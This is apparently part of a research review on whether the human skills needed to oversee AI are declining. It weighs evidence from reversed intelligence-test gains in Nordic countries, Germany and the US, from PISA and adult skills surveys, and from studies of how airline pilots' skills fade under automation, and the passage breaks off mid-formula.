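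AI-assisted oversight could reduce the number of competent people society needs. If one AI system checks the work of another, a hospital might not need an expert to read every scan, but someone must still decide whether to trust the checking system and investigate when the two disagree. A small group of excellent evaluators might be enough. Oversight would then depend less on average skill and more on keeping those few people.

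In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) argue that machines cannot take over all of this work. They accept that one machine may sometimes oversee another, but hold that people respond to situations in ways that no set of rules captures. A targeting system, for example, might correctly identify an enemy soldier but miss a moral reason not to shoot. The absence of rules does not by itself show that machines cannot do this work, because modern AI systems learn from examples and can do many things for which nobody has written rules. Wood and Rebera's claim that only people can take moral responsibility for the outcome is stronger.

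Responsibility alone does not require much expertise. Margondai and colleagues distinguish knowing what one wants from being able to verify that one has it, and suspect that only the ability to verify fades without practice. A patient can decide that a longer life matters more than avoiding side effects without knowing any medicine. But checking whether a treatment plan serves that aim requires someone who understands medicine, or a system that someone competent has found trustworthy.

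Limits on AI capability would tie safety even more closely to human skill. If the limit were set at the most advanced system that people could still check, a less skilled generation would have to lower it or accept more risk.

### Questions that divide the positions

The three positions differ on matters that evidence can at least partly settle.

1. **Is general ability falling from one birth cohort to the next?** None of the positions needs this to be true. A large fall would hurt the adaptation view most, because it relies on people learning new skills as they lose old ones.
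2. **Do practised skills fade when machines do the work?** Mitchell and colleagues think so. Appiah agrees that some do, and asks whether anyone still needs them.
3. **Do newcomers still learn?** If they do, deskilling may end with the people who have it now. If they don't, the adaptation view loses the competent beginners it takes for granted.
4. **Is the supply of experts shrinking?** A reserve of skilled people needs recruits, and so does the small group that would evaluate AI checkers.
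5. **Does checking require being able to do the work?** If people can learn to judge contracts without having drafted any, the argument that oversight erodes loses much of its force. If they can't, the AI orchestrator is a role for people who trained before AI, and it may disappear when they retire.
6. **Do remedies work?** Mitchell and colleagues, Appiah and Gutoreva and colleagues all want institutions or designers to protect human judgment, so their disagreement is largely about how much deliberate effort that takes. For someone who expects AI to leave every expert behind, training can only buy time, and its value depends on what developers do with that time.

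## Trends in intelligence test scores

Several countries have given nearly the same intelligence test to large numbers of young people for decades, so the results are the most direct evidence on whether general ability is falling from one birth cohort to the next. Scores rose for most of the twentieth century. James Flynn, a political scientist in New Zealand, documented the rise in the 1980s, and researchers now call it the Flynn effect. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores* (Hegelund, Teasdale and colleagues, 2021) cites two large meta-analyses that put the rise at about three IQ points per decade.

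The rise went unnoticed for a long time because test publishers recalibrate their tests to keep the average score at 100. A gain shows up only when different cohorts answer the same questions. According to Science Norway's *Our IQ is steadily declining*, Flynn and his colleagues found that an average American of 1900 would have scored about 70 by the standards of 2000, a score that today could lead to a diagnosis of mild intellectual disability. Hardly anyone believes that half the Americans of 1900 had this disability. Dworak, Revelle and Condon (2023) warn in *Looking for Flynn effects in a recent online U.S. adult sample* that higher scores do not mean a younger generation is smarter, and the same caution applies when scores fall.

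Intelligence test scores have fallen in several countries since the 1990s, a change known as the reverse Flynn effect. Dworak and colleagues cite a review of nine studies that reported declines of 0.4 to 4.3 points per decade.

### Brothers in Norway

The best-known evidence comes from Norway, where military service was compulsory for men and nearly all took an intelligence test at conscription. Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2018), in *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused*, analysed the scores of men born from 1962 to 1991. The average rose until the 1975 birth cohort, then fell about as clearly as it had risen.

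Some researchers suspected that less able parents were having more children. They thought the decline had been under way for decades, but that better schooling, nutrition and health had masked it until their benefits ran out. Bratsberg and Rogeberg tested this idea by identifying brothers in population registers.

Average test scores can fall because lower-scoring families have more children or because scores fall within families. Suppose that sons of the Berg family always score 110 and sons of the Dahl family always score 90. In 1975 each family has one son, and the average is 100. Ten years later the Bergs have one more son and the Dahls have three more. The younger boys average 95, although none of them scores lower than his older brother. Now suppose instead that each family has one more son, who scores five points below his brother. The younger boys, at 105 and 85, again average 95,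 but the whole fall is within families. Differences in family size cannot explain this fall. Genes cannot explain it either, because a younger brother does not on average inherit worse genes from the same two parents. Nor can immigration, which changes the mix of families but not the gap between brothers.

Norway looked like the second case. Younger brothers typically score a little lower than older ones even when the national average is steady, so the researchers had to separate the effect of birth order from that of birth year. *Norwegian IQ scores are falling* (Bratsberg, 2019) reports that their first method showed scores within families rising until around 1975 and then falling, though the fall was much smaller than the one across families.

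Their second method used families whose first two children were both boys, and made three further adjustments. It accounted for the fact that a boy with a very high score usually has a brother closer to the average. It let the gap between first and second sons change over time. It also corrected for missing scores. Towards the end of the period more men had no score, and these men tended to have low-scoring brothers, so the raw averages understated the fall. Both methods found a fall within families, but the trends within and across families matched completely only after the three adjustments.

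The birth records also count against the theory about family size, because more able Norwegian men had more children than less able ones. *Stability and change in male fertility patterns by cognitive ability* reports the same pattern among Swedish men born between 1951 and 1967.

Some change in the environment therefore affected younger brothers more than older ones. But comparing brothers cannot show whether the change lowered the younger ones' ability or only made the test harder for them. If some of the test's words were going out of use, a boy born in 1985 would know fewer of them than his brother born in 1977, and scores would fall within families, as they did. Rogeberg told Science Norway that he and Bratsberg had only the total scores, so they could not see how scores on each part of the test had changed.

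### Words, sums and patterns

In the Norwegian test, conscripts find the missing piece in a pattern of figures, choose a word that means the same as a given word, and solve arithmetic problems. Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree (2025) examined the three parts separately in *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal*. The total score rose until 1993, around when men born in 1975 reached conscription age, and most of the gain came from the figure patterns. The later fall came mainly from the word and arithmetic parts.

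People who do well on one part of an intelligence test tend to do well on the others, and researchers infer general ability from this tendency. If general ability had fallen, scores on all three parts should have fallen in proportion to how heavily each part draws on it. But scores on the figure patterns stayed high.

To compare cohorts fairly, a test must have measurement invariance, meaning it measures the same thing in the same way in each cohort. For example, a 1950s English vocabulary test might ask for a word meaning "wireless", with "radio" as the correct answer. Most young people of average ability would have known it then, but today many equally able people would think of an internet connection and choose something else. A test with enough questions like this would show a decline in ability even if there had been none.

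A common way to write this down is

x = τ + λη + ε

Here x is a person's score on one part of the test, and η is their ability relative to the average of a reference cohort. The loading λ is the number of points each unit of ability adds. The intercept τ is the expected score of someone with that average ability, and ε covers luck and all other influences on the score. If τ and λ are the same for every cohort, a fall in the average score must come from a fall in η. When "wireless" changes its meaning, τ falls, which lowers scores without any change in η.

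Nordmo and colleagues fitted models of this kind to the Norwegian scores. They attributed the fall to changes in the particular abilities that the word and arithmetic parts require and in how the test worked, not to changes in general ability.

The blogger Cremieux goes too far in *The Demise of the Flynn Effect* by taking this to mean that the population's intelligence has hardly changed, apart from what shifts in its make-up would predict. Wahlkrantz and Melin (2026), in *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries*, point out that a test can fail the invariance condition while ability really is declining. They also report that the figure-pattern part of the test measures poorly at the top of the scale and may have a ceiling. This weakens the evidence from that part, because it could miss a change among the most able conscripts. The test was also not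 entirely constant, because the armed forces modernised the arithmetic part in the 1960s and made it multiple-choice in the 1990s.

The lower arithmetic scores may also reflect a real loss. RiotIQ's *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal*, a test company's summary of the study, reports that the scores fell below their 1957 level. Rogeberg and Jon Martin Sundet, the psychologist whose team first noticed the Norwegian decline, suggest that young people calculate less by hand because they have calculators. If this speculation is right, part of the Norwegian decline is an early case of never-skilling, which would support the worry about particular skills rather than general ability.

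### Denmark and the change to computers

Denmark has an even longer series. Hegelund and colleagues studied more than 1.5 million men born between 1940 and 2000 who appeared before the draft board, which has used the same test questions since 1957. With the 1940 cohort's average set at 100, the average rose to 108.9 for men born in 1980. The gains shrank from 3.8 points across the cohorts born in the 1940s to 0.3 across those born in the 1970s. The average then fell by an estimated 0.6 points across the cohorts born in the 1980s and 1.3 across those born in the 1990s.

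These falls are small next to the earlier gain, and a change in the test may explain much of the second. The average dropped by a point between men born in 1991 and those born in 1992, just as the draft board replaced its paper booklet with a computer version. It then stopped falling. The peak in 1980 is an estimate, because complete scores are missing for men born between 1959 and 1986 and the researchers filled the gap with a fitted curve.

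Rising exemptions might also conceal a continuing fall in the Danish scores, which were level after 1992. Men with documented health problems can get an exemption without taking the test, and the share who did so rose from about 13% of those born in 1987 to about 20% of the youngest cohorts. The exempted men generally did worse on characteristics associated with lower scores, so their absence probably raised the average.

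### Reasoning scores among German pupils

The strongest evidence for a fall in reasoning itself comes from Germany. *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)* (Oberleiter, Patzl and colleagues, 2024) compared 19,474 pupils aged about 15 who took the same test of figure reasoning in 2012, 2018 or 2022, alongside the international PISA school tests. Pupils had 14 minutes to solve 16 problems by finding the next two shapes in a sequence. Scores fell by 4.7 to 5.2 points per decade, faster than they had typically risen in the twentieth century.

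The samples were nationally representative, and the test passed the checks for measurement invariance that the Norwegian one failed. It also used abstract shapes, which do not become outdated as words do. The result is therefore hard to reconcile with the view that outdated vocabulary alone explains the reverse Flynn effect.

However, pupils answered on paper in 2012 and on computers in 2018 and 2022, and between three quarters and nine tenths of the fall had happened by 2018. Oberleiter and colleagues argue that invariance rules out the change of format as the cause, but it rules out only a change that made some problems harder than others. If working on a screen made all 16 problems harder to a similar degree, the statistical model could not distinguish that from lower ability. The further fall from 2018 to 2022, when the format stayed the same, was about one point.

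### Volunteers in the United States

The United States has no series of conscript test scores. Dworak and colleagues instead used the answers of 394,378 adults who took a free online personality survey that included some reasoning questions between 2006 and 2018. They compared people of the same age across years, for every age from 18 to 60.

The overall score fell by about 2 points per decade. After adjustment for education and gender, the fall was about 3.5 points, and for people aged 18 to 22 it was between 4 and 6. After the same adjustment, scores for completing patterns fell by about 2 points per decade and scores for continuing series of letters or numbers fell by about 3. Verbal reasoning changed little. Scores for mentally rotating three-dimensional shapes, which the survey tested only from 2011, rose by about 2 points per decade.

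Participants chose to take the survey, and the kind of person who did so probably changed over time. Dworak and colleagues think that many early participants heard of it from an instructor, at a research conference or on an academic website, while later ones more often found it through social media. If so, the early group would have been unusually good at such questions and the later group closer to average, which would lower the scores even if Americans had not become less able. Later participants may also have tried less hard, though that would not explain why they did better at rotation, the hardest task.

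Adjusting for education does not solve this problem and may create another. As more people go to college, the average ability of students can fall because colleges admit a wider range of people. The average among people who don't go may fall too, because some of the most able people who would once have been in that group now attend college. Average scores would then fall at every level of education even though the average for the whole population had not changed.

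Scores fell for people in their fifties as well as for people in their twenties, which also makes a purely generational explanation less likely and suggests either a period effect or a change in who took part. Scores fell more steeply among the youngest, so there may be a cohort effect as well.

### Gains among Austrian aircrew

Not every recent study found a decline. *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence* (2025) covers 204 Austrian air force pilots and air traffic controllers who passed the selection process between 1992 and 2016. Average scores rose on all twelve parts of their test between 1992 and 2007. Ten parts remained in use until 2012, and scores rose on nine of them. Only three parts remained in use until 2016. Scores rose on verbal fluency and memory for digits but fell by 0.3 points a year on verbal analogies.

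This is weak evidence, even for people who recruit for demanding jobs. The study includes only people who met the air force's standards, so we can learn little from it about the general population. Several of the gains were too small to distinguish from chance, and others were too large to be plausible changes in ability. Scores on arithmetic word problems rose by 2.37 points a year, which would come to more than 35 points over the 15 years. A change in who applied, or in how the air force chose among them, is a more likely explanation.

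The study also tests the idea that scores now move in different directions because each generation specialises more. It compares people to decathletes who train more and more for one event. Their total score rises at first, but eventually falls because they lose more points in the other nine events than they gain in that one, although they are no worse as athletes. If this is right, performance on one kind of mental task should become less useful for predicting performance on others. *Inconsistent Flynn effect patterns may be due to a decreasing positive manifold* (2024) reports that this link has weakened in the Austrian population. It had not weakened among the aircrew, but a group of 204 is too small to settle the question.

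### What the tests establish

Average scores on some intelligence tests have fallen in some countries, and the fall in Norway is beyond serious doubt. Danish scores fell slightly. Finnish conscripts' scores fell by 2 points between 1997 and 2009, although Wahlkrantz and Melin found almost nothing published on how well the Finnish test works. Most of the long data series cover young men in rich Nordic countries, but Hegelund and colleagues cite a synthesis that reports falls in 13 countries, including some in Africa and the Americas.

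It is much less certain that general ability has fallen anywhere. If it had, scores on different kinds of tasks should have fallen together, and they did not.

| Country and period | Figure patterns | Word tasks | Number tasks | Mental rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, after 1993 | Held steady | Fell | Fell | Not tested |
| United States, 2006–2018 | Fell | Little change | Fell | Rose (from 2011) |
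| Germany, 2012–2022 | Fell | Not studied | Not studied | Not studied |

Norwegians' scores on pattern problems held steady, while Americans' and Germans' scores fell. The comparison is rough because both the tests and the people who took them differed. Still, a single decline in general ability would not easily explain these mixed results. The German result is the best reason not to dismiss such a decline, and repeating that test on computers would show whether scores have kept falling.

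Researchers have evidence against several explanations for the declines but are less sure what caused them. The comparison of brothers rules out differences in family size and immigration as the main cause in Norway. Earlier Danish work, summarised by Hegelund and colleagues, also found no sign that either had contributed, and pointed to the new test format and the growing number of exemptions. Worse nutrition or health would probably have lowered scores on every kind of task, but Dworak and colleagues did not find this in the United States. Changes in schooling are a plausible cause, since research cited by Rogeberg links each extra year of school to a gain of one to five IQ points. Less reading and more screen time are also plausible causes, but none of these studies tested them.

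Generative AI cannot have caused the declines, which began well before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Norwegian scores began falling in the 1990s, the American data end in 2018, and most of the German fall had happened by that year. These studies also cannot show how growing up with AI affects people's ability, since nearly everyone in them took the test before they could have used it.

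## Trends in school and adult skills, and what they imply for the number of experts

An evaluator has to read closely, handle numbers and weigh evidence. Two international surveys run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, measure these skills more directly than intelligence tests do. The Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) tests 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science, usually every three years. The Survey of Adult Skills tests people aged 16 to 65 about once a decade. Average scores on both have fallen in many countries. But experts come mostly from the upper part of the range, so their number depends on how scores there have changed.

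### Fifteen-year-olds since 2015

More than 760,000 pupils in 91 countries and economies took the PISA test in 2025, and the OECD published the results in September 2026. In *The State of Global Education, according to PISA*, Schleicher, the OECD's education director, reports that average scores across OECD countries fell between 2015 and 2025 by 28 points in reading, 22 in mathematics and 7 in science. He treats 20 points as roughly a year of learning, which would put the fall in reading at nearly a year and a half. The conversion is loose, since the OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* reports that pupils gain about 25 points a year in the United Kingdom but only about 10 in Serbia.

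Because PISA always tests people of the same age, the fall could be either a cohort effect or a period effect.

The OECD lists eleven countries and economies where science scores rose over the decade: Lithuania, the Slovak Republic, Türkiye, the Dominican Republic, Georgia, Macao, Montenegro, Qatar, Thailand, the United Arab Emirates and Uruguay. Türkiye gained almost 70 points. In countries outside the OECD, average scores also fell less than in OECD countries, by 16 points in reading and 8 in mathematics. These differences are hard to reconcile with a worldwide decline in young people's ability, and suggest that scores fell because of how particular societies raise and teach children.

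The reading results matter most for oversight, because pupils' success rates fell on the harder kinds of reading that checking an AI-written report requires. They fell fastest on questions about long texts. Between 2018 and 2022, they fell especially on questions that required pupils to evaluate what they read or combine several sources, and least on questions that only required them to find a single fact. Over the longer period to 2025, the declines were more even across question types, though long texts still accounted for a large part of them.

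Pupils also rushed more. The reading test opens with simple statements that pupils have to process quickly, and the share of pupils who answered these fast and wrongly rose from almost 7% in 2018 to 11% in 2025. The OECD also gives a figure of 9% for hasty reading, nearly double the 2018 level, but this seems to be a share of answers rather than pupils. Politis' *PISA 2025 Report Highlights Persistent Education Challenges in Cyprus*, a news report, describes it that way and puts the share in Cyprus at 24.9%, the highest of any country with data.

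PISA results do not affect pupils' grades, and in most countries pupils said they had put less effort into the test in 2025 than in 2018 or 2022. If lower effort explained the whole fall in scores, the fall would not be evidence of lost ability. The OECD's *Trends in reading scores over three PISA cycles* describes several checks of this explanation. If pupils now tired sooner, reading scores should have dropped most among those who took the reading test in the second hour, but more often than not they dropped more among those who took it first. Pupils also did not fill in the questionnaire more carelessly. Slightly fewer than in earlier rounds gave the same answer to every statement in a set that included partly contradictory ones, such as "I feel lonely at school" and "I make friends easily at school". These checks are evidence against a general loss of interest in the test, but they would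 not detect pupils who take care over a short questionnaire and give up on a long text.

### What may have caused the fall

The OECD points to several possible causes: less reading for pleasure, more time on social media, more absence from school, and lower curiosity and perseverance. It found that changes in the make-up of the pupil population do not explain the overall decline.

The evidence on classroom discipline is mixed. Teachers reported spending 16% of lesson time keeping order in 2024, up from 13% in 2018. But pupils reported better discipline in science lessons in 2025 than in 2015, according to the OECD's *Student school life and beyond*.

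The pandemic explains less of the decline in scores than one might expect. Swedish schools stayed open in the spring of 2020, while Costa Rican schools closed for about 20 weeks. Between 2022 and 2025, reading scores fell by 21 points in Sweden and hardly changed in Costa Rica. This comparison leaves out any damage done by 2022, but scores in many countries were falling well before the pandemic.

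PISA 2025 also included questions about AI. In OECD countries, 46% of pupils used a chatbot at least weekly to help them learn, and only 14% never or almost never used one for schoolwork. Pupils who used AI for particular tasks, such as summarising a text or drafting an essay, scored about 20 points lower in science than pupils who did not. But pupils who used AI weekly "to help me learn" scored about the same as non-users of similar social background, while those who did so daily or only occasionally scored lower.

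These are correlations. A pupil who struggles with a text has more reason to ask a chatbot to summarise it, so weak reading may lead to AI use rather than the reverse. Social background does not explain the gap, because non-users tend to come from poorer families, which would normally lower their scores. Experiments in which researchers decide who gets the chatbot give better evidence of how it affects learning.

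As with the intelligence tests, AI can explain at most part of the decline. Half of the decade's fall in reading and more than half of the fall in mathematics had happened by the 2022 test, before chatbots were in wide use.

### Adults since the first survey

The Survey of Adult Skills includes people already at work, so it is better evidence than PISA about those who oversee AI now. About 160,000 adults in 31 countries and economies took part in the 2023 round, and 27 of these had also taken part in the first round. The OECD's *How adults’ proficiency in key information-processing skills has changed* reports that literacy fell in 11 of the 27, did not change significantly in 14, and rose in two, Finland and Denmark. Numeracy rose in eight and fell in seven.

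Declining ability among younger generations does not appear to be the main cause of the fall in literacy, because the fall was not most widespread among the youngest adults. People aged 55 to 65 did worse than people of that age in the first round in 12 countries. People aged 16 to 24 did worse in eight countries and better in England, Finland and Norway.

The results for people with a university degree or similar qualification are more worrying, since most evaluators come from this group. Their average literacy fell in 13 countries and rose only in Finland. As with the American test scores, wider access to university may explain part of the decline, because it can lower graduates' average literacy without reducing the number of excellent readers in the country.

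The share of adults with tertiary education rose in all of these countries except Israel, New Zealand and Poland. The average numeracy of tertiary-educated adults also fell in those three, so wider access cannot explain the decline there.

Comparisons between the two rounds have several weaknesses:

- **Timing.** Most countries took the first test in 2011–12, but five did so in 2014–15 and Hungary in 2017. The OECD therefore gives no average change across countries.
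- **Content.** The second round had more digital texts and put more weight on judging whether information is accurate and relevant. Many questions appeared in both rounds, which allows the OECD to put the scores on one scale, with some added uncertainty.
- **Format.** Everyone used a tablet in 2023, whereas about a quarter of people had answered the first round on paper and the rest on laptops. A field trial supported comparing the formats.
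- **Who took part.** The OECD leaves out of the comparison people who could not speak the language of the test and gave only a short interview in 2023. It also urges caution about Poland, which had the largest fall in literacy (31 points), because many people there answered in unusual ways.

Changes in the population explain some of the falls. Literacy scores in Austria fell by 11.9 points, but adjusting for age, gender and immigrant background reduces the fall to 5.6 points, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

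### What a lower average does to the top

Suppose that in some demanding field only people at least two standard deviations above the average can become competent evaluators. This threshold is arbitrary and chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. People in real professions also need interest, persistence and good teaching.

Test scores roughly follow a normal curve, the familiar bell shape. On such a curve 2.28% of people are above the bar. Now let the average fall by *d* standard deviations and the spread become *k* times as wide, while the bar stays where it was. The share above it becomes

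share = 1 − Φ((2 + d) / k)

where Φ(z) is the proportion of people who score less than z standard deviations above the average.

| Change | Distance from new average to bar, in new standard deviations | Share above the bar |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 2.28% |
| Average falls by 0.2 | 2.20 | 1.39% |
| Average falls by 0.2, spread 5% wider | 2.10 | 1.81% |
| Average falls by 0.2, spread 10% wider | 2.00 | 2.28% |

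If everyone's ability falls by 0.2 standard deviations, equivalent to three IQ points, nearly four in ten potential evaluators no longer qualify. If the average falls by the same amount but the spread of ability widens by 5%, almost half of those people still qualify, because people near the top lose less than people near the bottom, or lose nothing.

Both effects grow as the bar rises. With a bar at three standard deviations, the same fall in the average halves the share of people above it, from 0.135% to 0.069%, but a spread about 7% wider would restore the original share. A small change in spread can therefore outweigh a noticeable change in the average, which makes the average a poor guide to the number of people with exceptional ability.

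Changes of this size have happened in PISA. The gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles in science is 258 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 100 points if scores are normally distributed. If mathematics scores are about as spread out, their 22-point fall since 2015 is slightly more than 0.2 standard deviations. The science gap also widened by more than 15 points, or about 6%, between 2018 and 2025.

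### High achievers

The table shows OECD figures for how the shares of weak and strong pupils changed between 2015 and 2025, on average across OECD countries. Pupils at the OECD's top two levels, 5 and 6, are a reasonable stand-in for potential evaluators, because those who reach these levels in science can spot flawed interpretations of data and judge whether a source is credible.

| Subject | Average score | Share of pupils below the basic level | Share of pupils at the top two levels |
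|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | −28 points | +10 percentage points | −2 percentage points |
| Mathematics | −22 points | +9 percentage points | −2 percentage points |
| Science | −7 points | +3 percentage points | No change |

In science, the best tenth of pupils have scored about the same since PISA began measuring trends in the subject in 2006. In reading and mathematics, high achievers' scores fell over the decade, though less than low achievers' did. A loss of two percentage points is sizeable for such a small group. In science, for comparison, only 7% of pupils reach the top two levels.

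The most recent reading results are less reassuring. Between 2022 and 2025, the 90th percentile fell by 13 points, almost as much as the average, which fell by 14. In mathematics, the 90th percentile fell by 5 points, while the average fell by 9. The 90th percentile is only about 1.3 standard deviations above the average, so these figures don't show what happened to the top 2%.

Over the decade, the share of top performers in science grew in the United States, Korea, Chinese Taipei and Türkiye, among others. In eight countries and economies, it shrank while the share of low performers grew.

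Among adults, high-level numeracy changed more favourably than high-level literacy. The share of adults at the two highest levels of numeracy rose in at least 13 countries and fell in five: Hungary, Lithuania, New Zealand, Poland and the Slovak Republic. The equivalent share for literacy rose in at least six countries, including Germany and Norway, and fell in at least five, including Korea.

Socially advantaged pupils' scores fell sharply between 2022 and 2025, by 20 points in reading, 14 in mathematics and 8 in science. Disadvantaged pupils lost 4 points in reading, with no clear change in mathematics or science. These figures do not show a collapse among the best pupils, because advantaged pupils are not all high achievers. Social background accounts for only 12% of the variation in science scores within countries, and about one advantaged pupil in eight is a low performer in science.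 The fall could still affect the supply of experts in professions that recruit heavily from well-off families.

### Learning after 15 and the growth in graduates

Someone who took PISA in 2025 is unlikely to qualify as a radiologist before about 2040, and may read much better by then. The OECD compared pupils who took PISA in 2009 with people born at about the same time who took the Survey of Adult Skills at around 30. Average literacy was higher at 30 than at 15 in Canada, England, Germany, Japan and several other places, and about the same in Hungary, Korea and Lithuania. The comparison is rough, because the two tests differ and the OECD did not follow the same individuals, but it shows that a generation's scores at 15 do not determine its skills in adulthood.

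The number of experts also depends on how many able people get the chance to train. Suppose a birth cohort has 100,000 people, and the bar for high ability is two standard deviations above the original average. Before the average falls, 2,280 people are above the bar, and if half of them go to university, 1,140 become graduates. If the average falls by 0.2 standard deviations, only 1,390 people in a cohort of the same size are above the bar, but if 82% of them go to university, the country has as many highly able graduates as before.

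The share of adults aged 25 to 65 with tertiary education rose in 24 of the 27 countries and economies that took part in both rounds of the adult survey. In Ireland, Korea and the Flemish Region of Belgium, it rose by more than 14 percentage points between 2012 and 2023. How much this adds to the supply of evaluators depends on who the new graduates are. If able people from poor families used to miss out on tertiary education, wider access can more than make up for a modest fall in scores. Once nearly all the most able people attend, further expansion produces more graduates but few additional people skilled enough to be evaluators.

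Poorer countries have more room to gain. Over the decade, the share of 15-year-olds who were in school and far enough along to take PISA rose by 11 to 24 percentage points in Cambodia, Ecuador, El Salvador, Lebanon, Morocco and Paraguay. Enrolling pupils who would once have left school tends to lower a country's average, so the OECD also tracked the score that the top quarter of all 15-year-olds reached, including those out of school. That score rose in all three subjects in Cambodia, and in science and mathematics in Paraguay. The world could therefore gain capable young people even while averages in rich countries fall, provided that universities and employers then train them.

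Average and low-end skills matter more where ordinary users oversee AI, for instance by approving an agent's actions one at a time. In OECD countries, 20% of 15-year-olds now fall below the basic level in all three subjects, up from 16% in 2022. Only 46% said both that they check how credible a source is and that they trust scientific evidence more than common sense. Having more excellent radiologists would not help these pupils judge whether an agent's plan is safe to approve.

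## What automation did to pilots' skills

Evidence from airline pilots can help show whether a particular skill fades when a machine takes over the work, which national averages cannot do. Few people have supervised automation for as long as pilots have. The first autopilots date from 1912, and computerised cockpits arrived in the late 1970s. Researchers can also switch off the automation in a simulator and measure pilots' unaided performance without endangering anyone.

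### Flying by hand and keeping track

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator at NASA. The pilots had flown 17,844 hours on average, nearly three quarters of them in aircraft with a flight management computer, which stores the route and guides the aircraft along it. All 16 had once practised flying by hand from the basic instruments often, but only two still did so even occasionally, and none practised navigating without the computer.

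The researchers compared three levels of automation. With full automation, the autopilot moved the controls. At the middle level, pilots steered by hand but followed the flight director, a display that shows which way to steer. At the lowest level, they had only the basic instruments. In a separate test, they navigated without the computer and its map, using radio beacons and charts. Errors included straying more than 10 knots from the assigned speed or 300 feet from the assigned altitude.

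| Skill | Task | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hand control, basic instruments only | Staying on course during arrival | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| | Holding assigned speed during arrival | 7 of 48 (15%) |
| | Holding assigned altitude during arrival | 5 of 48 (10%) |
| | Staying on the descent path to the runway | 2 of 16 (13%) |
| Navigation without the computer | Reaching a radio beacon | 1 of 16 (6%) |
| | Reaching assigned altitudes | 5 of 32 (16%) |
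| | Setting the final approach course | 4 of 16 (25%) |
| | Identifying the point for abandoning the landing | 7 of 16 (44%) |
| | Flying the right heading after abandoning it | 6 of 16 (38%) |

Pilots could still fly by hand fairly well. Even with full automation, they missed 8% of speed assignments and 2% of altitude assignments during arrival. They missed more without it, but the increase was not statistically significant. The exception was the climb after an abandoned landing, when pilots have a lot to do at once. There they missed 12 of 32 speed assignments in one condition and 2 of 32 in the other. The paper's table lists the worse result under basic instruments, but its text lists it under the flight director.

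The pilots did worse at navigation, and only one completed it without an error. Four pilots read an altitude from the chart, said it aloud, and then failed to descend to it. They could still tune the radio equipment and reach the beacon, but they made mistakes when they had to work out where they were and what came next, a task Casner described to Inside Science as "flat-out intellectual work".

The researchers also secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures, then made instruments fail. When a pilot's altimeter lagged, all 16 said something was wrong, but only 11 checked it against the other altimeters, and 12 strayed from their altitude. When the heading indicator was off, only nine worked out the problem. When every airspeed reading was wrong, 15 set off the stall warning, which sounds when the wings are close to losing lift, and half the pilots did so at least four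 times. Those who had practised with puzzling instrument readings in refresher training did no better.

These pilots were therefore much better at noticing a problem than at diagnosing it and avoiding its consequences. But nobody had tested them when they navigated by hand every day, so some of the errors may reflect hard tasks rather than lost skill. Licensing standards provide a rough baseline for hand control. In *Diminishing Skills?*, Gillen (2010) had 30 airline pilots fly five basic manoeuvres without automation, and their performance fell below the US standard for an airline pilot's certificate. Captains had to meet that standard to qualify, which suggests that hand control fades too.

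### Pilots whose thoughts wandered

About every two minutes, an experimenter asked Casner's pilots whether they were thinking about the flight or something else. They were thinking about something else 20% of the time when the computer was navigating and 5% of the time when they were navigating on their own. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and triggered more stall warnings during the airspeed failure (0.76).

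Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their navigation skills if they follow the computer's work closely and lose them if they do not. If so, people can practice a skill while supervising a machine, provided they think along with it. But easily distracted pilots might make more errors in a simulator however much skill they have kept. As with the radiologists who missed cancers when reading with AI, the results do not show whether the errors came from inattention or lost skill. With 16 pilots, the true correlation between inattention and navigation errors could also be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8.

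### How quickly skills fade

Casner and colleagues built on a 1971 study by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, and described it as a test of pilots after four months without flying. *Degradation of Learned Skills* (Gardlin and Sitterley, 1972) summarises a 1960 report by the same three researchers, evidently on the same experiment. In that summary, the subjects were 26 undergraduates, who had four hours of classes and then five or ten 50-minute sessions in a ground trainer, and returned after about 121 days.

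The students' performance on procedures had declined most. Their extra errors came to 16.5% of all possible errors in the ten-session group and 20.1% in the five-session group. In controlling the aircraft, the ten-session group had become significantly worse only at holding airspeed, while the five-session group had also become worse at holding altitude and bank. Both groups regained their earlier level of control within four sessions. The experiment measured what beginners forget in four months, so it is a poor guide to how fast a captain with 17,000 hours would forget the same things.

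Manual control can also fade. Gardlin and Sitterley describe an experiment by Hammerton in which 18 people learned to steer a spot of light onto a target with a small joystick. At the end of basic training, they needed about 10 seconds. Six months later, those who had received only basic training needed about 40 seconds, and those who had trained further needed about 19. In a companion report on simulated space flight, *Degradation of Learned Skills* (1972), Sitterley and Berge found that manual control stayed acceptable for two months and then worsened by a factor of 1.7 to 3.1.

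Gardlin and Sitterley reject a sharp division between the two types of skill. They argue that procedures are usually less organised than steering, because in steering each movement of the controls leads naturally to the next, while a list of switches may have no obvious order. How thoroughly someone learned a task and how well its parts fit together may matter as much as whether it is manual or mental.

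*Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024), a study for the US aviation regulator, examined which mental skills fade when airliner pilots stop flying. It compared three groups of eight pilots: those flying regularly, those who had stopped 6 to 12 months earlier, and those who had stopped 12 to 24 months earlier. Pilots retained the basic principles of flight control and engines better than their knowledge of what the autopilot and flight management system do and how they interact. Their ability to gather information, combine it and make estimates seemed to suffer more than their ability to plan and predict.

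The groups were small, and the study measured the effect of time away from flying altogether, not of time spent supervising automation. But the result suggests that people forget how an automated system behaves sooner than they forget the principles of their field, and an overseer needs both. Some gaps were unrelated to time away. Half of the 24 pilots, spread across the groups, had trouble programming and checking a holding pattern, the circuit an aircraft flies while it waits.

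Precise rates of decay need careful checking. Leonidov (2025), in *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, uses the formula

R(t) = R(0) · e^(−λt)

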